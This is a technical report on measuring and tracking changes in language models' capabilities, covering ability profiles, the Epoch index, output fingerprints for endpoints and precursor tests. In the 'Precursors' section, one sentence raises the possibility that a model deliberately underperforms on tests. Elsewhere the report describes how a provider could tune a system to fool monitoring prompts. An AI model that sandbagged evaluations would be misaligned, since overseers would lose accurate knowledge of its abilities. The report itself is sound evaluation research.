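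If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 0.5 in January has a(θ − b) = 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If its ability rises to 1.5 by June, its chance rises to 73%. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the same improvement would raise the chance from 44% to 56%. If the item had discrimination 2 but difficulty −3, the model would succeed more than 99% of the time in both months. The best items for detecting a change therefore have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's ability.

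Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce a table of results from many test-takers.

Principal component analysis also starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies the most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation without being correlated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the correlations between benchmarks.

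Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, the first component often resembles an overall average. Suppose it is 0.7 × programming + 0.7 × biology. This component doesn't change for the assistant whose programming score fell by 20 points and whose biology score rose by 20. A tester who kept only the first component would therefore miss the change, but a second component, 0.7 × programming − 0.7 × biology, falls by 28.

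The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses a single number for each model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. The formula is the one from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b serves as its discrimination parameter. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as before.

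Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but overlaps connect the results. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B help to place A and C on the same scale. To strengthen these connections, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

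The formula depends on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every C and D would not change its predictions. Neither would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, a much wider gap. The public index applies the same approach to newer data and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

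Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. They also looked at where the predictions went wrong. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different abilities. If a model got better at coding and worse at interpreting images, the index might hardly change, and the shift would show up only in these prediction errors.

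### Profiles with uncertainty

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) wanted to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They rated items as in ADeLe, but with their own list of 18 capabilities, such as planning, several kinds of memory and understanding other people. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings barely correlated for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so Prunty and colleagues dropped both capabilities. Many of the other 16 were hard to separate because items that demanded one also tended to demand another, so Prunty and colleagues merged them into eight.

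Their statistical model starts from a margin for each capability that an item requires:

margin = c_k − D_jk

Here c_k is the system's level of capability *k*, on a logarithmic scale, and D_jk is the demand that item *j* makes on it. The next step is to combine the margins. If a strength can make up for a weakness, the average margin is appropriate. If the weakest capability limits the result, the smallest margin is. Prunty and colleagues chose a formula between the two:

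z = α − log(average of exp(−margin))

The probability of success is σ(z), and α is an intercept that raises or lowers the chance of success on all items. Suppose α is 0 and an item needs two capabilities, with margins of +1 and −1. The average margin would give a 50% chance of success, the smallest would give 27%, and the compromise gives 39%.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each capability and revises that range using the system's successes and failures. The starting range, called the prior, is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The revised range is narrow if the items provide a lot of information about a capability, but stays wide if few items require that capability or if the items that do always make other demands too.

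The standard deviation of each capability estimate helps a tester avoid reading too much into small changes. For the six real systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled, the average standard deviation was between 0.15 and 0.42, depending on the capability. If two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.57. A drop from 4.2 to 3.9 would then be weak evidence that the capability had changed.

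Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents with known profiles. The correlation between the true and estimated values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight capabilities. However, they used the same statistical model to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method can recover a profile when its assumptions hold. It is still unclear whether real systems combine their abilities as the model assumes.

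The six real systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similarly shaped profiles. All were relatively strong in language, factual memory and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and working out how to use them. The best systems differed from the rest mainly in planning and integrating information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

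Prunty and colleagues profiled these models without tools or external memory. They note that in a deployed system, a program that tracks objects could make up for a model's weakness at doing so.

### Which profiles suit tracking?

A method that works well for comparing models at one time may work badly for tracking one model over several months.

| | ADeLe | Item response and factor methods, including the Epoch index | Bayesian profile |
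|---|---|---|---|
| Can other models in the sample change a model's score? | No | Yes | Its overall level, but hardly its shape |
| Can the test become too easy? | Yes, without harder items | Yes, without harder benchmarks | Yes, without harder items |
| Do the dimensions have a clear meaning? | Yes, from the rubrics | Often not | Mostly, though some are mergers |
| Does it cover rare dangerous abilities? | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

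Item response and factor methods usually estimate all models' scores together, so adding new models can change the scores of old, unchanged ones. This matters less for people, because samples of people are fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues note that AI models change so quickly that two factor analyses published within months of each other found different factors. ADeLe avoids the problem by using only the results of the model under test.

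ADeLe scores depend on the model that rates the items. Prunty and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, while Gemini 3 Flash gave higher ratings for factual memory. If a tester switched to a new rater between January and June, an unchanged model could appear to have gained or lost abilities. A tracker should therefore keep the original ratings.

The Bayesian profile has a less obvious weakness, which is that raising every capability by the same amount and lowering the intercept to match leaves its predictions unchanged. When Prunty and colleagues gave each simulated agent its own intercept, they recovered the shapes of the profiles with a correlation of 0.92, but the overall levels with a correlation of only 0.12. When all the agents shared one intercept, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. A tester who profiled an updated model on its own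 could see that planning had improved relative to language, but could miss an equal improvement in every capability.

**Saturation.** A test is saturated when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the ADeLe team's claim that its method addresses this problem. The scales do address it, since they have no upper limit, but few of the test items reach level 5, and the best models solved a good share of those. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gave it half the total weight, so ability scores above 5 depend heavily on this assumption. The strongest model tested, o1, answered 84% of the items correctly, and developers have since released much more capable models. Zhou and colleagues propose harder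 items and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

Prunty and colleagues had even fewer hard items, with none at level 5 in any of the eight capabilities. Yet the six systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory. A score so far above the demands of the items depends a good deal on the assumed curve and the prior.

Epoch can extend its index by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, but new benchmarks add uncertainty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark on which few models have yet done well.

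The profiles differ in how easily a tester can interpret a change. If an ADeLe score for logical reasoning falls, the tester can read the rubric and look at the items the model now fails. A principal component has no rubric, so the tester has to guess its meaning from the benchmarks with the largest weights. The Bayesian profile is in between. Its capabilities have definitions, but a change in a merged capability could come from any of its parts.

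None of these methods would reliably detect a new dangerous ability as narrow as culturing one particular pathogen. ADeLe puts all of biology on the same scale as physics and astronomy, so the effect on the score could be tiny. The choice of items adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues used public benchmarks and at one stage discarded the 0.9% of items for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the text. Questions on dangerous subjects seem especially likely to trigger such a filter. A developer worried about pathogens or hacking needs dedicated tests as well as a general profile.

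*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of ADeLe's co-authors, anticipates extending the method to propensities (what a system tends to do). This could be useful for safety, but it would not fill the gap in the method's coverage of dangerous capabilities.

### Shared capabilities in health care

A hospital may use one language model to summarise notes, write referral letters and prepare discharge instructions. One proposal for clinical language models is to organise monitoring by the capabilities that tasks share, such as summarising, rather than by task, because a fault in a shared capability can affect many tasks at once.

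Suppose five tasks involve summarising, and staff check 200 outputs from each every month. After an update, the model starts leaving out important details, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. In each task, the number of errors rises from 4 to 8, which could easily happen by chance. Across all five tasks, it rises from 20 to 40 in 1,000 outputs, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

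Pooling works less well if the fault affects only one task. The total would then rise from 20 to 24, and the hospital would probably miss the fault. The grouping also has to be right, since two tasks both called "summarising" may need quite different abilities. One way to check is to rate samples of each task on demand scales.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as a way to link a model's results to its specific strengths and weaknesses. But the rubrics draw largely on human psychology, and a model may solve the same problem in a different way. Prunty and colleagues argue that people rely heavily on planning and on memory for procedures when they program, whereas AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. If so, a rating for planning measures how hard the task is for a person and may do little to explain why a model fails. Similarly,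 a model may answer questions about false beliefs because it has seen many similar stories, without working out what anyone in the story believes.

The best reason to think that human categories reflect something about what models find difficult is that ratings based on them help to predict failures on unfamiliar benchmarks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the ratings predicted these failures better than either of the text-based classifiers did, and the classifier that used word embeddings did no better than chance.

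This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes tasks hard for models as well as people, but weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues achieved similar accuracy with only six of the dimensions, and some demands tend to rise together, with two correlations above 0.8. The classifier may be relying on general difficulty and a few details about the subject.

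Tracking also needs a different test of how well a profile predicts results. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and tested it on new tasks. To validate a profile for tracking, a researcher could profile two versions of the same model, use the difference to predict which new tasks only the later version will solve, and then run both versions on those tasks. If the later version has a higher planning score, most of its gains should be on tasks that demand a lot of planning. If the gains are just as large on tasks that need no planning, the higher score reflects an improvement in something other than planning.

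## Output fingerprints: detecting that something changed

Building a capability profile takes thousands of test questions, so most testers can't afford to repeat it every day. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was only $5 a day (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Monitoring hundreds of models requires a much cheaper method.

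An output fingerprint is a statistical record of a system's outputs on fixed prompts. A tester compares fingerprints taken at different times to find out whether the system has changed in any way. The prompts can be trivial. For example, language models asked to pick a number at random give some numbers more often than others, and the most common numbers differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple multiple-choice prompts to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. The check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model.

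Testers would need fingerprints less if providers reliably labelled every change, but Abraham and Bucknall found that few disclose enough. OpenAI's API does return a code meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded this code 69,600 times over two months for six model names. They concluded that none of the names, including dated snapshots, pointed to one configuration consistently enough for the code to be a reliable label.

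A tester also can't just check whether today's answers match yesterday's. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, but even then its answers can vary. Servers process requests in batches, and changes in batch size or hardware cause small numerical differences that can change the answer. A fingerprint therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

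### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that does this continuously. It monitors an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, using only the text of the model's answers.

For each fingerprint, Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set several times. It converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. To compare two fingerprints, it calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

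distance = 2 × mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are answers from the first fingerprint, Y and Y′ are answers from the second, and the double bars stand for the distance between two embeddings. Suppose a model asked to call a coin toss answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, and the embeddings of the two answers are one unit apart. If it still splits its answers evenly later, all three means are ½ and the energy distance is 0. If it later answers "heads" every time, the distance is 2 × ½ − ½ − 0 = ½. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts.

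Because answers vary, even an unchanged model will rarely produce a total of exactly 0. A permutation test estimates how large a total could arise by chance. The program mixes each prompt's answers from both fingerprints, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and then recalculates the total. It repeats this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence of a change.

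A tester who raised an alarm whenever an hourly p-value fell below 0.05 would get about one false alarm a day from a model that never changed. Stability Monitor instead compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and uses e-values to combine the evidence from all the comparisons so far. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, so it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 20 by luck. A tester who combines e-values in a suitable way can keep adding evidence without raising that risk. Once the evidence passes a fixed threshold, the program records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

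Leshin and colleagues validated the system on models they ran themselves. They took hourly fingerprints, then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1 |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

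The temperature change was subtle. A model that gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time at 0.7 will give it about 62% of the time at 0.6. Stability Monitor needed 18 hours of evidence to detect the change, and would need three days if it took a fingerprint every four hours. It raised exactly one alarm for each change and no others. However, Leshin and colleagues don't report how often it would raise false alarms over several months.

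They also monitored several companies that host Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. The fingerprints were distinctive enough to show which company was hosting the model. In December an alarm went off for another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

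### Log-probabilities, near-ties and writing style

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called log-probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They average each candidate's log-probability over several requests, then calculate how much these averages changed between two periods. They use a permutation test to check whether the change is larger than chance would explain.

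Fine-tuning a model on one subject, such as chemistry, typically adjusts all its weights, which slightly shifts its output probabilities on unrelated prompts too. Even a reply to the prompt "x" could therefore reveal that someone has retrained the model.

To test this, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing some weights or adding noise. They then calculated how likely an altered model was to show more change than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and asking 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark scored 0.878. An earlier method that compares passages of text, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is cost. At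 GPT-4.1's prices, one log-probability request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the questions.

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one adjustment of the weights using one conversation. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In one test model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

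The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began rejecting GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens, which makes each check more expensive.

Largely the same team developed a method that needs only text, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. If only those two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

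P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

where the gap is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied, and an update then raises the first one's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would be very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%. If one token had been well ahead from the start, a low temperature would have hidden the change, because the model would have given the same answer both times.

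To find near-ties, the team sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Later checks need only three answers per prompt. A prompt with two tied tokens will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time, but the chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand.

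On a larger set of altered models, the near-tie method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best text-only alternative scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The near-tie method scored 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The team found near-ties at 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The method failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was never visible. An update can also break the ties, and the tester then has to search for new ones.

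In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use large samples of ordinary writing instead. They generated thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with five older OpenAI models and measured features such as word count, sentiment and range of vocabulary. For each feature, they applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of January's texts and 55% of June's are under 100 words, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points.

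Word count worked best. Collecting so many texts takes time, and the developer might update the model partway through, so Dima and colleagues tested mixtures of two models' writing. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count nearly always detected a difference of three percentage points in the share of texts that came from the second model. With 22,000, it usually detected a difference of two points.

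They also added a line to the system prompt of Meta's Llama 3 that described it as "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but told it to ignore the description. Individual book reviews still looked normal, but average sentiment across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. When the line said "brightest and happiest" instead, sentiment also fell, to 0.48. A tester who saw only the second fall would have been unlikely to guess its cause.

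| Method | Access needed | Size of a check | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short requests | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | None during validation |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | One request an hour, pooled over several hours | One fine-tuning step | Unknown on live services |
| Near-tie prompts | First token of the text | 15 short requests | One fine-tuning step, somewhat less reliably | Unknown on live services |
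| Linguistic features | Text | 11,000 to 22,000 texts | A two- or three-point shift in a mixture | None in five same-model comparisons |

### Changes on live services

False-alarm rates on live services are hard to estimate because outsiders rarely learn whether a service actually changed. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 checks a year for each endpoint, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint.

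When Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to track 189 endpoints for more than four months, they therefore counted a change only if the movement was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

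The near-tie method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The host Together AI confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog. In January 2026 it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the gap between their rates doesn't show which method is more accurate.

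### Are fingerprints capability signatures?

Fingerprints are not specific enough to serve as capability signatures, because they can change when capability stays the same. In Stability Monitor's validation, changing the software that ran the model triggered the alarm as quickly as switching to a completely different model. Parasail's new hardware also triggered it. Log-probability tracking flagged one endpoint where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts tokens into text. Miao and colleagues found that a configuration change can make an endpoint fail their test even when the model is the same. They add that the test can't distinguish a substituted model from added tools or retrieval.

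In all these cases the outputs or their probabilities had changed, so the alarms correctly indicated a change. They could still be false alarms for someone monitoring capability. Quantization is less clear, because it may or may not reduce a model's performance.

A less sensitive fingerprint wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gao and colleagues' method on quantized models. For the smaller models, the method detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, the rate expected from chance. Yet differences in the software running the model, which matter less than quantization, could still produce false results.

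The size of a shift in a fingerprint isn't a good guide to whether the model's abilities changed. When GPT-4's answers to questions about prime numbers became much shorter in 2023, almost any fingerprint that included those questions would have shifted a lot, but the shorter answers could not show whether the model had lost any mathematical ability.

Fingerprints can also miss changes in capability. Suppose the coding assistant from the first section sends simple requests to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. The prompt "x" would probably always go to the small model, so the fingerprint would stay the same even if the company greatly improved the large one. If the company instead relaxed its filter on questions about breaking into computers, users could get more help with hacking, but harmless prompts would still produce the same answers.

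A bigger thinking budget could also go undetected, because the model might begin its reasoning with the same token and continue for longer. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a test of the first token can miss changes in response length, though they consider such changes rare. If customers discover a better way to use the assistant, no fingerprint should change, because the assistant itself hasn't changed.

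### Identity without ability

Some signatures identify a model's weights far more precisely than a fingerprint does. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues use the order in which a model ranks its possible next tokens as a signature. In its last step, a model calculates every token's score from a shorter list of numbers, which limits the possible orders. In a toy model where the list is a single number h and three tokens have scores h, 2h and 3h, only two of the six orders are possible, 1-2-3 and 3-2-1. Real models have many thousands of tokens, and a long ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other.

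Someone who has a copy of the weights can therefore check whether a ranking could have come from them. The signature is also hard to forge. Finlayson and colleagues prove that constructing another final layer that allows the same rankings is, in general, computationally intractable.

But the signature is far too sensitive to track capability. After a single training update that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the new version could not have produced any of the 100 full rankings tested. An update that small probably made no practical difference to what the model could do. A failed match shows that the weights are different, but the new version could be better, worse or equally good.

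A match means that earlier test results still apply to these weights. It doesn't show whether those results were right, or whether the tester had found the best way to use the model. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly divide any safety claim into two parts, which system somebody tested and whether that system has the property in question, and an identity check helps only with the first.

The classifiers in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* have the same limitation, even though they use correctness as one signal. They attributed 97% of responses from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint to GPT-5, but only 13% of those one reseller sold as GPT-5. This strongly suggests that the reseller was substituting another model, but a customer would need a separate test to learn how much worse the substitute was at a particular job.

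### A cheap alarm

Fingerprints are most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for this purpose. At the rate they observed, a tester who ran a full capability evaluation after every alarm would do so less than once a year for the average endpoint, instead of every day. (Whether an alarm should create a legal duty to test again is a separate question.)

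This works only if the endpoint's fingerprints are normally stable. On DeepInfra's Kimi endpoint, almost every fingerprint would have triggered a new evaluation. For such endpoints, the tester could compare each shift with the endpoint's usual variation, as Chauvin and colleagues do, though they might then miss a modest but important change.

A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the monitoring prompts and return the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider going further by tuning the new system to match the old one on the prompts that testers are likely to use. Keeping the prompts secret would make this harder. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that treating the prompts differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

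Fingerprints can miss important changes even when nobody is hiding anything, so testers should also run capability tests on a regular schedule and whenever a provider announces new tools or a larger thinking budget. When a fingerprint test does flag a change, the result gives little indication of which abilities to test first.

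## Signals that a particular capability changed

After a fingerprint alarm, evaluators look for evidence of which of the coding assistant's abilities has changed that takes less work to gather than running a full set of tests. They draw on test scores, usage records, and the model's internals.

### One score out of line

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

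A tester can therefore predict how much each score should rise when a model improves in general. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, and a large residual suggests that one ability has changed on its own. In this invented example, past models show how many points each test gains per unit of general ability:

| Test | January score | Points per unit | June, predicted | June, actual | Residual |
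|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Programming | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Reading | 70 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Hacking | 30 | 8 | 38 | 55 | +17 |

The mathematics, programming and reading scores all fit a general gain of exactly one unit. The hacking score rose by 25 points, but the general gain explains 8 of them, leaving 17 unexplained.

The tester should leave the hacking test out when estimating general ability. An ordinary least-squares fit to all four tests would put the general gain at about 1.5 units. The hacking residual would shrink to 13 points, and the mathematics score would appear almost 5 points too low, although it rose exactly as expected.

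This effect complicates a finding in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). A general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. After removing this factor, Krakauer found that the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities masked by the general one. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's residuals must add up to roughly zero. A high residual on one benchmark must be offset by lower ones on the others, and this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

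The pairs of benchmarks that stayed positively correlated are better evidence of specialised abilities, but some of these correlations changed over time. The residuals on MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) had a correlation of 0.92 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 0.13 for models from the next six months. Each period had at most eight models, and Krakauer describes much of the analysis as provisional. Adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, noticeably changed how the general factor weighted the five benchmarks. A tester who re-estimates the factor every few months could therefore see an unchanged model's residuals move.

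Residuals of moderate size are common. Ho and colleagues found that their one-number index left about 19% of the variation in scores unexplained on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Even a residual well above the measurement error may not correspond to an ability that can be named. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares 14 models on 950 metrics and reports a residual of 0.082, with a median measurement error of 0.027. Yet the unexplained part was spread over many small components, with no clear second ability among them.

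Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a possible second dimension in benchmark scores, beyond general capability, though it was only borderline significant. A model's score on this dimension rises with its performance on tests of operating software and falls with its performance on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

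Scores on different tests normally move together, and the reason they do determines how surprising an isolated jump should be. If a single underlying ability drives them all, a jump in one score is odd, and the tester should suspect leaked answers or a changed test. If scores move together because developers work on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand, one could easily jump ahead of the others. Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" slight evidence for the second explanation.

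Profiles with several dimensions can show such jumps directly, but they need a lot of data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fitted four abilities to a table with only 6% of its cells filled. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the team assumed that expert humans do at least as well as average ones on every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for ranking models but less suited to tracking changes in them, because a model with few scores will tend to look improved whether or not it is.

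Testers also can't be sure which tests measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study that tried to sort the tasks on a public leaderboard into several distinct abilities. The groupings didn't fit the scores, so the researchers settled for a general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

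Above all, a residual alone isn't enough to identify its cause. If the provider had relaxed the assistant's filter on questions about breaking into computers, the assistant's hacking score could have risen by the same 17 points with no change in the model's skill. A better harness for that one test could also have produced the increase.

### Precursors

Some abilities depend on easier ones that improve first. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, independently, it will complete the task in about 0.1% of attempts. At 70% per step it will complete about 3%, and at 90% about 35%. A tester who ran the whole task 20 times would probably see no successes at either 50% or 70%, but tests of the individual steps would show the improvement clearly.

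The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some developers have begun to use such tests. These tests break hard tasks into component skills, arrange tasks by difficulty or give partial credit. Developers can also measure how well a model predicts scientific text during training, before it can answer many questions about the science. The Forum warns that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean in practice. It recommends a closer look when a score departs sharply from the past pattern. This sometimes applies to unexpectedly low scores too, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

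Component tests can raise false alarms, because a system that is good at nine steps of a task but very bad at the tenth still fails the whole task. They can also miss a real gain if the system finds a way to do the task without the tested steps.

Fine-tuning can serve as a different kind of precursor test. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until their training passes a certain point, and then improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict that point using only models that hadn't reached it.

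They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and used versions saved at many stages of training. They ranked these versions by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. On each task, the scores roughly followed

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score at chance level, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how steeply scores rise after that. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, improvement began at a higher loss, in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. They described the movement with a second formula, in which D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data:

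E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 200. Extending this trend to the five or so examples that fit in an ordinary prompt suggests that improvement would begin at a loss near 1.8. The tester can make this forecast even if no existing model has a loss that low.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 3-billion-weight models and checked the forecasts against the larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to find out how early the method would have worked:

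| Benchmark | Subject | Advance warning, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1.9 |

A warning of 4.3 means that the first model to beat chance took 4.3 times as much compute to train as the strongest model used to make the forecast. The team also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which all of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. The method predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion weights, but the team couldn't test this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model had only 70 billion.

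The method has limited use once a system is released. It requires the weights, a series of saved versions and many fine-tuning runs, so in practice only the developer could apply it to a closed model. Because it forecasts from pre-training loss, it also cannot predict gains from new tools, longer thinking or further post-training. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

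### Traces of use

A provider can also check its logs, which may record what tasks the system completed, how long it worked without help and what tools it called. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that monitoring deployed models may be especially valuable for new kinds of ability, since users work with them in ways that testers may not anticipate.

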